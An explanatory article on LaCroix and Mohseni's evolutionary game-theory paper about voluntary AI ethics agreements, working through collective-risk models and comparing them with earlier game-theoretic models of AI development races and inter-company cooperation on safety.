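# "The Tragedy of the AI Commons" and game-theoretic models of AI racing

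## The paper's question and the game theory behind it

"The Tragedy of the AI Commons" is a paper by two philosophers, Travis LaCroix and Aydin Mohseni, about voluntary agreements on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, companies and professional bodies have written many such agreements, and following one usually means giving something up, such as a faster release or a profitable product. LaCroix and Mohseni ask when people will make that sacrifice if nobody can force them to. They use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and in particular evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads through a population.

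LaCroix and Mohseni both earned their doctorates in Logic and Philosophy of Science at the University of California, Irvine. Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who has written widely on the evolution of cooperation, sat on both dissertation committees, according to LaCroix's *Curriculum Vitae* and Mohseni's *Curriculum Vitae* (2022). LaCroix then worked under the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio at Mila, the AI institute in Montréal, and now teaches at Durham University. Mohseni now teaches at Carnegie Mellon University. They posted a preprint of "The Tragedy of the AI Commons" in 2020. The philosophy journal *Synthese* published the paper in 2022 as article 289 of volume 200, according to LaCroix's *Research* page. A companion manuscript, which they presented as a conference poster in 2021, examines the separate question of whether people who say they will cooperate actually do.

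"The Tragedy of the AI Commons" responds to the large number of AI ethics principles already published. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena counted 84 sets in a 2019 survey, *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines*, and almost none had any means of enforcement. They were soft law, meaning declarations, principles and codes that are not legally binding.

There was also some evidence that codes of this kind do little. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that each posed an ethical problem. They told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, and compared their answers with those of a control group. Reviewing the code beforehand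 "did not appear to influence their responses", Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), the university where the three did the work. The study did not test what a code does in a workplace where most colleagues already follow it, which is closer to LaCroix and Mohseni's question. They also cite a warning from medicine, where research by Jonathan Lomas and colleagues around 1990 found that guidelines could fail to change practice even when practitioners agreed with them.

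LaCroix and Mohseni examine the incentives of those who might sign up to AI principles, whereas other critics had objected to the principles' content or lack of enforcement. They classify the situation as a social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. Parties cooperate by accepting the burden of following a shared norm and defect by ignoring the norm to avoid that burden.

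### Two games with two labs

The standard example of a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. In an AI version, two labs each decide whether to follow a norm of testing products before release. Following it costs a lab 3 units of profit but raises public trust in AI, which is worth 2 units to each lab, whether or not that lab tests. If both follow the norm, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only one does, it gets 2 − 3 = −1 and its rival gets 2 at no cost. The table lists Lab A's result first.

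| | Lab B follows the norm | Lab B ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A follows the norm** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Lab A ignores it** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Lab B follows the norm, Lab A gets 2 by ignoring it and 1 by following it. If B ignores the norm, A gets 0 by ignoring it and −1 by following it. So A does better by ignoring the norm whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both labs therefore ignore it and get 0, when each would have got 1 if both had followed it.

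Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either lab could raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by defecting.

With many players, the same structure becomes the tragedy of the commons, a phrase that Garrett Hardin made famous in a 1968 essay and that LaCroix and Mohseni adapt for their title. *Social Impact*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, gives an example in which 100 people each choose whether to drive or walk. Driving is worth 10 to the driver but does 100 units of damage that everyone shares equally. Walking is worth 1 and does no damage. Drivers bear only 1 unit of the damage from their own trip, so they gain 9 by driving, compared with 1 by walking. But if all 100 people drive, each gains 10 and suffers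 100 units of damage.

The game changes if the norm is worth 4 to each lab when both follow it and nothing otherwise. A safety label might work this way if customers trust it only when every lab carries it. Following the norm still lowers a lab's payoff by 3, so two cooperators still get 1 each and two defectors still get 0. A lone cooperator, however, gets −3, and its rival gets 0 instead of the 2 it got in the earlier game, so a lab no longer gains by exploiting a cooperative rival. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

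The stag hunt has two Nash equilibria, one where both labs follow the norm and one where neither does. If a lab thinks its rival will follow the norm with probability *q*, following it has an expected payoff of 4*q* − 3 and ignoring it has a payoff of 0, so the lab should follow the norm only if *q* is above three quarters. A credible assurance that others will cooperate can therefore be enough to get a lab to cooperate. The same assurance doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab that is certain its rival will cooperate still gets a higher payoff by defecting, so somebody has to change the payoffs.

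### Copying instead of calculating

The reasoning so far assumes that players know the payoffs and work out their best choice. Players in an evolutionary game don't need to understand it. Strategies spread through a population because people copy those that earn higher payoffs. The method began in biology, where successful organisms leave more offspring, but LaCroix and Mohseni have the cultural version in mind, in which strategies spread by copying.

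The usual equation for a very large population is the replicator equation. Write *x* for the fraction of people who cooperate, and *f*<sub>C</sub> and *f*<sub>D</sub> for the average earnings of cooperators and defectors. Then

rate of change of *x* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*f*<sub>C</sub> − *f*<sub>D</sub>).

The last bracket sets the direction of change, so cooperation grows when cooperators earn more. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) makes change slow when either type is rare, because copying requires both someone to imitate and someone who has not yet switched.

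This equation can be applied to the two lab games by assuming a large population of labs that meet in random pairs. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators earn 2*x* − 1 on average and defectors earn 2*x*. Cooperators earn 1 less at every value of *x*, so cooperation dies out from any starting point. In the stag hunt, the difference between cooperators' and defectors' average payoffs is 4*x* − 3, which is positive only when *x* is above 0.75. A population that starts with 80% cooperators therefore moves to full cooperation, and one that starts with 70% moves to full defection.

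The tipping point is still three quarters, but it now refers to the share of people who cooperate rather than to what one lab believed. Finding a Nash equilibrium does not settle whether a population would ever reach it. The evolutionary model describes how cooperation changes from a given starting point, and its main contribution to a question about ethics agreements is that we can ask how much cooperation an agreement needs at the outset to sustain itself.

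### The collective-risk dilemma

The feature LaCroix and Mohseni care most about is a shared danger that a group avoids only if enough of its members act. Neither two-player game has this feature, which comes from research on climate change. Manfred Milinski and colleagues turned it into an experiment with real money in *The Collective-risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008).

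*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), which reports a partial repeat of the original experiment, describes the design. Six people each received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. The group's target was €120. If the group reached it, everyone kept the money they had not contributed, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the group fell short, its members lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

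A fair share is €2 a round, or €20 in all, which leaves each player €20 to take home if the group succeeds. If nobody contributes, each player keeps €40 but may lose it, so the average result is €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50%, and €36 when it is 10%. Paying the fair share therefore gives the group higher average earnings at 90% risk, the same at 50%, and lower at 10%.

Most groups missed the target. This is unsurprising at 10% risk, where failing was more profitable. The result at 90% risk is harder to explain, because only about half the groups succeeded even though success left each member with five times as much on average. A high risk evidently helps, but people still fear paying into a fund that falls short anyway.

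Knowing where the threshold lies seems to matter too. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran a differently designed experiment and found that a known threshold made collective action almost certain, even when the size of the loss was uncertain. When the location of the threshold was uncertain, the game became a prisoner's dilemma again and cooperation collapsed. This is awkward for AI ethics, since nobody can say what share of developers has to follow a norm before it protects anyone.

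LaCroix and Mohseni adapt the evolutionary model of this dilemma from Santos and Pacheco's *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons* (2011). People from a larger population form groups of *N*. Each person starts with the same endowment, and cooperators give up a fraction *c* of theirs. If a group has at least *M* cooperators, its members keep what they have left. Otherwise they lose it with probability *r*, the risk.

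Defectors in a mixed group always end up richer than the cooperators beside them, but it doesn't follow that rational players in a single round will defect, as Santos and Pacheco write. In their main example, groups have six members, the threshold is three contributors, and contributing costs one tenth of the endowment. Suppose that failure means certain loss, and that two members have contributed and a third is deciding. The third member is pivotal, because contributing would bring the group to its threshold and leave that member with 90% of the endowment, while refusing would leave nothing. So a group with exactly three cooperators is a Nash equilibrium whenever the risk exceeds the cost, and a group with none is another. The game partly resembles a stag hunt, because one person's effort is wasted without the others, and partly a prisoner's dilemma, because once three members contribute,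 the other three do best by contributing nothing.

Being pivotal also drives the evolutionary result. A cooperator and a defector who face the same five partners have different prospects of avoiding the loss only if exactly two of those partners cooperate. Cooperation therefore spreads when

*r* × (probability that exactly *M* − 1 of the others cooperate) > *c*.

With no risk, the left side is zero and cooperation disappears, as in the prisoner's dilemma. When loss is certain, the example has two balance points, at about 12% and 74% cooperators. Below 12%, cooperators mostly land in groups that fail, and they die out. Between the two points, they earn more than defectors and multiply. Above 74%, most groups would succeed without any given member's help, so defectors earn more and the share of cooperators falls back. The population can settle at 74%, with both types persisting. Halving the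 risk moves the balance points to roughly 20% and 63%, which makes cooperation harder to start and less common once established. Below a risk of about 29%, both points vanish and only defection remains.

A very large population that starts below the lower point stays there, but a small one can escape. Santos and Pacheco simulated 50 people who sometimes copied the wrong person or switched strategies at random. When the risk was high, these accidents pushed the population above the lower point, and it spent most of its time with cooperators in the majority, wherever it had started.

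They also varied group size from 4 to 48 members, and cooperation did best in small groups. The inequality above explains why. Suppose half the population cooperates and a group needs half its members to cooperate. One person's chance of being pivotal is about 31% in a group of 6 but only about 11% in a group of 48, so the same contribution has much less influence on the outcome in the larger group. Santos and Pacheco concluded that local climate agreements might do better than world summits, and Pacheco, Vasconcelos and Santos (2014) returned to climate governance after what they considered a long list of failed summits. LaCroix and Mohseni apply the argument for small groups to AI.

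Santos and Pacheco called their own model a "bare metaphor" for many collective dilemmas, since it leaves out how much each party gives and what each knows about the others. It also holds the perceived risk fixed while behaviour changes. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* (2024) treats that as a gap in nearly all work on the dilemma, because people's sense of danger presumably shifts as policies take hold. LaCroix and Mohseni's version has the same gap. It mainly changes the model by stating the threshold as a share of the group and letting failure destroy only part of what people own.

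Two earlier papers applied game theory to AI development, and both focus more on competition between developers than on signing up to principles. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman ask how much safety rival teams will give up to be first to build a powerful AI. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield ask what would make it worthwhile for competing companies to cooperate on safety when the market rewards cutting corners.

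## How the LaCroix and Mohseni model works

In the January 2021 preprint of *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni model AI researchers as a population of 100 people randomly sorted into groups of *N*, where *N* ranges from 1 to 20. Each person either follows a proposed norm or ignores it. A group represents a laboratory, a university department or some other unit that can sustain its own norms. However, because the groups are random, nobody in the model has lasting colleagues.

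As in Santos and Pacheco's model, cooperators give up a fraction *c* of their endowment, which here starts at 1. The cost could be extra work on safety or a lucrative project they turned down. The threshold *p*\* is the share of the group that must cooperate. Multiplying it by *N* and rounding up gives the number of cooperators the group needs, *M*. If the group has fewer than *M*, its members expect to lose a fraction *m* of their endowment with probability *r*. Both numbers describe what people believe about the danger, which may be far from the truth. Their product *rm* is the perceived expected loss, and it gives these average payoffs:

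| | Group reaches the threshold | Group falls short |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 1 − *c* | 1 − *c* − *rm* |
| **Defector** | 1 | 1 − *rm* |

Defectors' payoffs are *c* higher than cooperators' in both columns. A player can gain by cooperating only if doing so moves the whole group from the right-hand column to the left.

### Copying, noise and the long run

People change strategy by a copying rule called the Fermi process. At each step the model picks two people at random, and the first adopts the second's strategy with probability

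1 / (1 + e<sup>λ(own payoff − other's payoff)</sup>).

The intensity of selection, λ, sets how strongly payoffs affect whom people copy. LaCroix and Mohseni use λ = 5, which makes copying fairly noisy. A person has a 62% chance of copying someone whose strategy earns 0.1 more than their own, and a 38% chance of copying someone whose strategy earns 0.1 less. People compare each strategy's average payoff across the population, so nobody considers whether a particular group succeeded. The mutation rate is 0.10, so one step in ten adds or removes a cooperator at random, regardless of payoffs. These random changes represent experiments and mistakes.

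The model has two main outputs. The direction of selection is whether the number of cooperators will probably rise or fall from its current level. The stationary distribution is the share of time the population spends at each number of cooperators in the long run. These outputs can support different conclusions. William Sandholm explains in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that an equation for the expected direction of movement approximates this kind of random process well over a finite period. Given enough time, however, a series of chance events can move the population from one stable state to another.

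LaCroix and Mohseni sort their results into four outcomes. In the first, universal defection is the only stable state, and the population stays near it. In the second and third, universal defection and a mixture of cooperators and defectors are both stable. The population spends most of its time near universal defection in the second outcome and near the mixture in the third. In the fourth, which they call rare, universal cooperation is the only stable state. They count cooperation as successful if the population mostly stays near the mixture or near universal cooperation.

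### When cooperation spreads

The condition for cooperation to spread is the one from Santos and Pacheco's model, with *rm* in place of *r*. Cooperating always costs *c*, and it saves an expected loss of *rm* only for someone who is pivotal. If a share *x* of the population cooperates, the difference between the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors is therefore

*f*<sub>C</sub> − *f*<sub>D</sub> = *rm* × *P* − *c*,

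where *P* is the chance of being pivotal, meaning that exactly *M* − 1 of a person's *N* − 1 partners cooperate:

*P* = (ways to choose *M* − 1 people from *N* − 1) × *x*<sup>*M* − 1</sup> × (1 − *x*)<sup>*N* − *M*</sup>.

Cooperation spreads when *rm* × *P* is greater than *c*. Since *P* can't exceed 1, a norm can't spread if its cost, *c*, is greater than the perceived expected loss, *rm*.

The chance of being pivotal is highest when *x* = (*M* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and this maximum determines the highest cost of a norm that a group of each size could support. The table gives the results for a threshold of one half and a perceived expected loss of 0.5. The last column shows the values of *x* at which cooperation grows if the norm costs a tenth of the endowment.

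| Group size *N* | Cooperators needed | Highest chance of being pivotal | Cooperation can spread only if *c* is below | At *c* = 0.1, cooperation grows when cooperators make up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | any share |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | less than 80% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.19 | 24% to 76% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 33% to 56% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.09 | no share |

In groups of 20, the norm in the last column can't spread from any starting point, even though everyone would get 0.9 if all cooperated and expects only 0.5 if nobody does. It can't spread because one person's choice so rarely decides the outcome. LaCroix and Mohseni compare this to the paradox of voting, in which a single vote almost never decides a large election, so a voter who considers only their effect on the result has little reason to turn out.

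For groups of 5 and 10, the lower percentage is a tipping point and the upper one is where the population settles.

The same formula shows that the four outcomes don't cover every case. If a single cooperator is enough to protect a group of two or more, as in the second row, universal defection isn't stable when the norm costs less than *rm*, and the population moves toward a mixture from any starting point. If every member must cooperate to protect the group, universal defection and universal cooperation are both stable and no mixture is, as in the stag hunt. Universal cooperation is the sole stable state only in groups of one or when the norm costs almost nothing. This fits LaCroix and Mohseni's description of it as rare, and it also means that nobody should expect it from a real agreement.

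### Cost, perceived loss and threshold

LaCroix and Mohseni map the outcomes for groups of 2, 5, 10 and 20 while varying two quantities at a time. Norms do better when they cost less, but a low cost isn't enough. One set of maps fixes the cost at 1% of the endowment and the threshold at one half. By the condition above, cooperation then has no chance in groups of five unless people expect to lose more than 2.7% of what they have. The figure rises to 3.8% in groups of ten and 5.5% in groups of twenty.

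LaCroix and Mohseni point out that people in the model respond identically to unlikely disasters and likely nuisances of the same expected size. For example, a 2% chance of losing everything has the same effect on behaviour as a certain loss of 2%. This is because the model uses average payoffs, so probability and severity matter only through their product. Using averages is convenient, but real people often treat a small chance of ruin quite differently from a small certain loss, and much of the argument about AI concerns chances of ruin.

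LaCroix and Mohseni report that lowering the threshold, the share of a group that must cooperate, generally makes cooperation more likely, as long as at least one member must still cooperate. The table below applies the condition to groups of ten, with a cost of 0.1 and a perceived expected loss of 0.5.

| Cooperators needed out of 10 | Share of cooperators needed for growth to begin | Share where the population settles | Groups that then reach the threshold |
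|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 27% | 79% |
| 5 | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| 10 | 84% | 100% | 100% |

A low threshold makes cooperation much easier to start, which supports LaCroix and Mohseni's finding, but it also leaves most people defecting and about a fifth of groups falling short. A rule that requires everyone to cooperate has the opposite properties. Once all ten members cooperate, each of them is pivotal, so cooperation remains stable at any cost up to the full expected loss. This state is hard to reach, because 84% of the population must already cooperate before the rest have a reason to join. LaCroix and Mohseni's long-run measure is useful because it accounts for the possibility that a population will almost never reach a cooperative state, however stable that state would be.

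### Errors in the preprint's appendices

Several formulas in the preprint's technical appendix contain errors, so anyone who uses them to reproduce these numbers will get strange results. The formula for a cooperator's average payoff should divide a total by the share of cooperators, but it leaves out the division. As printed, the average payoffs are *x* × *f*<sub>C</sub> for cooperators and (1 − *x*) × *f*<sub>D</sub> for defectors, so cooperators appear to do well merely because there are many of them. The copying probabilities have a reversed sign, which would make the strategy that earns less spread. The appendix also misstates the payoffs within a group. Before any cost, it gives members 2 − *rm* instead of 1 if the group reaches the threshold, and nothing if the group falls short. The index letters in the formula for the stationary distribution don't match.

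All of these errors look like slips in the write-up and probably didn't affect the simulations. The numbered equations in the main text give the group payoffs and the copying rule correctly. The appendix's formula for the direction of selection has the right sign, although it omits a constant factor that depends on the mutation rate. The missing division also conflicts with the reported results. If the other errors were corrected but the division were still missing, universal cooperation would be stable at any cost short of the entire endowment, and universal defection could never be the only stable state.

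A more substantial problem is that LaCroix and Mohseni state a false theorem. In Proposition C.3, they claim that selection for cooperation always weakens as groups get larger, but it can strengthen. Suppose 10% of people cooperate and the threshold is one half. Groups of three need two cooperators, so a member is pivotal if exactly one of two partners cooperates. The probability of this is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Groups of four also need two cooperators, but now a member is pivotal if exactly one of three partners cooperates, and the probability rises to 3 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.24. With a perceived expected loss of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1, cooperators do worse than defectors in groups of three and better in groups of four.

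The proof contains an error where it differentiates with respect to group size, *N*. It holds the probabilities of the different group compositions fixed, although they also change with *N*.

These exceptions are limited. At a threshold of one half, they come from rounding, because two out of three is a stricter requirement than two out of four. If we compare only even group sizes, or only odd ones, adding members never raises the chance of being pivotal. Averaged evenly over all possible shares of cooperators from 0 to 100%, that chance is exactly 1/*N* whatever the threshold, so it always falls as the group grows. Larger groups therefore weaken the case for cooperating overall, but a policymaker choosing between groups of three and four shouldn't rely on the rule. The companion results on cost and perceived loss have no exceptions, because *c* enters the condition with a minus sign and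 *rm* multiplies a quantity that is never negative.

### How far the results depend on the settings

LaCroix and Mohseni describe their results as "robust under any reasonable sensitivity analysis". They argue that changing the intensity of selection or the mutation rate doesn't alter whether selection favours cooperation. With *k* cooperators in a population of *Z*, the expected change in one step is

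(1 − μ) × (*k*/*Z*) × ((*Z* − *k*)/(*Z* − 1)) × tanh(λ(*f*<sub>C</sub> − *f*<sub>D</sub>)/2),

where μ is the mutation rate. The function tanh is positive when its argument is positive and negative when it is negative. So for any λ above zero and any μ below 1, cooperators tend to increase exactly when they earn more. The claim is correct for the direction of selection, and the condition *rm* × *P* > *c* would survive a switch to any copying rule under which the better-paid strategy spreads.

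It is not correct for the long run, and two of the four outcomes differ only in the long run. In groups of five with a threshold of one half, a perceived expected loss of 0.5 and a cost of 0.12, universal defection and a mixture of about 72% cooperators are both stable. With the errors in the preprint's formulas corrected, cooperators are in the majority about 95% of the time at the paper's settings (λ = 5 and μ = 0.10), and roughly 64% of the time if λ is lowered to 1.

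Lowering the mutation rate has an even larger effect. With the same payoffs, cooperation goes from usual to almost absent as mutations become very rare. Once everyone uses the same strategy, copying changes nothing and only a mutation can introduce the other strategy, so the population spends nearly all its time at universal defection or universal cooperation. The split between them depends on the sum of *f*<sub>C</sub> − *f*<sub>D</sub> over the 99 mixed states, which is 10 − 11.88 = −1.88. The ratio of time at universal cooperation to time at universal defection is therefore e<sup>5 × −1.88</sup>, or about 1 to 12,000.

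Mohseni had addressed this issue in *Stochastic Stability and Disagreements between Dynamics* (2019), where he compared the replicator equation with the Moran process. In the Moran process, people pass on their strategy in proportion to its payoff, and each newcomer replaces someone chosen at random. He mentions the Fermi process only as a close relative of the Moran process. He looked at games in which the rarer strategy tends to do better. The replicator equation predicts a lasting mixture of strategies in these games, while the standard analysis of the Moran process predicts that one strategy will take over.

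Mohseni traced the conflict between the replicator equation and the Moran process to stochastic stability analysis, a technique for calculating what happens as the mutation rate shrinks to zero. The usual explanation had been that the replicator equation describes the short run and the Moran process the long run. A version of the paper in his doctoral dissertation, *Essays on the Epistemology of Science* (2021), gives an example with 100 individuals and a mutation rate of 1%. The replicator equation predicts that two thirds will use the first strategy, and stochastic stability analysis predicts that all of them will. When Mohseni calculated the long-run distribution directly, it peaked at 67 individuals using the first strategy.

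So the two rules can agree even in the long run if mutation is frequent enough. For two-player games of this type, Mohseni proved that the most common state is a mixture whenever the mutation rate is greater than 1/(*N* + 2), where *N* is the population size. For 100 people, that threshold is just under 1%. (The dissertation says just over 10% in its discussion of cultural evolution, which must be a slip, since its own example meets the condition at 1%.) Traulsen, Pacheco and Imhof had already noted in *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* (2006) that the notions of stability for infinite and finite populations can give conflicting predictions, even when the finite population is large.

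Mohseni's theorem doesn't carry over directly to AI agreements, because it covers two-player games and he expected the analysis to change with more players. Mutation also works differently in the two models. In Mohseni's version, mutations push the population towards an even split, because the more common strategy has more people who might abandon it. In the AI preprint's formula, a mutation is as likely to add a cooperator as to remove one, however many there are. When payoffs have no effect and the mutation rate is 0.10, Mohseni's process spends the most time at an even split, whereas the AI model spends about three times as long at each extreme, universal defection and universal cooperation, as at exactly 50 cooperators. In his dissertation, Mohseni advised computing long-run behaviour using realistic values for population size, mutation and selection. LaCroix and Mohseni do compute it,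 but they give no evidence that a mutation rate of 0.10 or a selection intensity of 5 describes AI researchers.

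## How the earlier models of AI competition differ

LaCroix and Mohseni's model has no prize to win, and cooperation only prevents a loss. The two earlier papers on AI competition assume a prize for finishing first, which changes what developers are tempted to do and who suffers when they do it.

### A race scored by capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *K*, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI then works with probability equal to its own *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

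A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Here *e* is enmity, how much a team loses if a rival succeeds first. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A larger range of ability, *K*, makes ability matter more compared with skipping precautions, since skipping all of them adds only 1 to a team's score.

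Armstrong and colleagues work out the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what teams know.

If teams don't know any capabilities, even their own, they all choose the same safety level, *s*. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by *K*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of races that the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at *s* = *K*/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if that number exceeds 1.

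If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk.

If everyone's capability is public, only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, matters. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's safety, *s*. Its expected payoff is then just under *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win, so it does better by overtaking whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*. The leader protects its position by lowering its safety to Δ/*e*. When enmity, *e*, is 1, a leader with a margin of 0.2 runs an 80% risk of disaster.

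With enmity 1 and a capability range of 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 0.60 |
| Only their own | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Everyone's | 0.42 | 0.67 |

Information raises the risk because some teams learn from it that cutting corners is worthwhile. Two teams with no information about capability both choose full safety here. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones cut corners, but a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes some risk whenever the second team is close behind. With two teams, this happens when the margin is below 1, which is the case in three quarters of races. As *K* grows, close races become rare much more slowly than races in which every team is weak.

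Ignorance is always safest in this model, but either of the other two cases can be the riskier one. At enmity 0.5 and a capability range of 1, the risk with two teams is 56% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if all capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest more sharing when both enmity and the importance of capability are low, and more secrecy otherwise. They add that secrecy can damage the trust that agreements need.

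Adding teams always increases risk when capabilities are public, and also when nobody knows them, unless *K* is large enough for full safety. When teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce risk, because the winner is less likely to be weak. For example, at an enmity of 0.5 and a range of 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

### What happens when luck matters

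In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the competitor with the best score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes winning a matter of probability instead. Its two competitors are states, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how reliably a lead results in victory. At a decisiveness of 6, for example, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

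Ignorance is still at least as safe as private information, where each state knows only its own capability. Public information, where states also see each other's capabilities, is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are likely to decide the race. In the main example, with enmity 0.9 and a capability range of 1.44, public information is more dangerous above a decisiveness of 6 and safer below it. The danger comes from close rivals, who have the most to gain from cutting corners when a tiny lead is decisive. As luck plays a larger part, they quickly become more cautious.

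The warning against information in *Racing to the Precipice* depends heavily on its assumption about how decisive the race is. Anyone deciding today whether labs should disclose their capabilities would need to know this, but Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that it is hard to measure. They offer historical illustrations instead. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits the model's prediction that a state that thinks it is behind will take risks, but it is a weak test because they chose it to illustrate the model.

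In an extension of the model, the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster. Each state is then less cautious, because its caution lowers its own chance of winning but reduces the danger for both. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is 1 and both contribute equally to the danger, the formula for their safety level gives half the value it gives when only the winner can cause a disaster.

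### Why a company might cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, study companies that sell AI products. Companies in most industries have reasons to make safe products even when they compete. For example, a drug company that wants to reach the market early still runs trials. Askell and colleagues attribute these reasons to market forces, liability law and regulation, and argue that each may be too weak in AI.

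Customers can't easily judge whether a complex model is safe, so they can't pay more for safer ones. The developer may not know either. Many of the people harmed will be neither customers nor shareholders, and a company can't pay damages beyond what it owns, so it has little reason to worry about the largest accidents. Regulators often lack the technical knowledge they need, and companies can move abroad. If one system suddenly put its owner years ahead, customers and courts might react too late to matter.

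Competition then adds a reason to hurry. Askell and colleagues describe the choice with four payoffs. A company gets *a* if both it and its rival cooperate by developing responsibly, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone, and *d* if both defect. If it thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Their five factors correspond to the five letters. Cooperation becomes more attractive with high trust (a larger *p*), shared upside (a larger *a*), low exposure (a smaller loss at *b*), low advantage (a smaller *c*) and shared downside (a smaller *d*). OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives examples from other industries. A maker of USB connectors has a low advantage if it ignores the standard, because its connectors wouldn't fit anything. Electronics firms that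 switched to lead-free solder for the European market had low exposure, because a rival that kept using lead couldn't sell there.

Trust works differently from the other four. The condition can be rewritten as

*p*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*).

In a prisoner's dilemma, *c* is larger than *a* and *d* is larger than *b*, so no value of *p* satisfies the condition. The earlier example with two labs had *a* = 1, *b* = −1, *c* = 2 and *d* = 0. If customers punish a careless lab when they can compare it with a careful one, reducing its payoff by 1.5, the payoff from defecting alone falls from 2 to 0.5. Cooperating is then the better choice if *p* is above two thirds. The game has become a stag hunt, in which a lab's best choice depends on whether it trusts the other to cooperate.

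Askell and colleagues build this possibility into their definition of a collective action problem. The usual definition requires that each party gain by defecting whatever the others do, while theirs requires only that each gain by defecting given what it expects the others to do. Their definition therefore leaves a role for building trust, which the usual one rules out. They also note that trust can backfire when a company prefers to do the opposite of its rival, as can happen in LaCroix and Mohseni's model once enough others cooperate.

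They propose four strategies:

- correcting false beliefs about AI risks and about how far companies' interests conflict
- working together on shared research and engineering problems
- opening more of AI development to oversight and feedback
- rewarding high safety standards and penalising low ones

The call for openness conflicts less with *Racing to the Precipice* than it seems to, because the two papers mostly discuss different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues worry about companies learning how capable their rivals are, while Askell and colleagues want companies to learn how careful their rivals are. A company could publish its safety tests without revealing how close it is to its next breakthrough, although in practice a good safety report often also reveals a fair amount about capability.

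### Three different problems

The table compares the two papers with LaCroix and Mohseni's.

| | LaCroix and Mohseni | Armstrong and colleagues | Askell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Researchers in small groups | Teams building the first powerful AI | Companies selling AI |
| What they choose | To follow or ignore a norm | A safety level from 0 to 1 | To develop responsibly or not |
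| Who bears the loss | Members of the group that failed | Every team | The company, its customers and outsiders |
| Whether anyone wins a race | No | Yes, one team | Being first pays, but the race may never end |
| More participants | Larger groups usually cooperate less | Usually more risk | Left as an open question |
| More information | Helps if people had underestimated the danger | More risk than under complete ignorance | Helps if it shows that rivals are careful |

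The most important difference is who bears the loss. In LaCroix and Mohseni's model, a laboratory that meets its threshold is safe whatever happens in other laboratories. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, ninety-nine careful teams get nothing if the hundredth wins and causes a disaster. Small groups look much better in the first model than in the second. Which model fits depends on the norm. A department that keeps poor records of its data mostly hurts itself and the people in the data, whereas a lab that loses control of a very capable system could hurt everyone.

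LaCroix and Mohseni don't discuss this difference in the January 2021 preprint, which cites neither of the two earlier papers. They write that their framework "has yet to be applied" to cooperation on AI safety and ethics. That was no longer true, because Han, Pereira and colleagues had already built an evolutionary model of an AI race in *To regulate or not* (2019). Their model uses the same copying rule and a population of 100.

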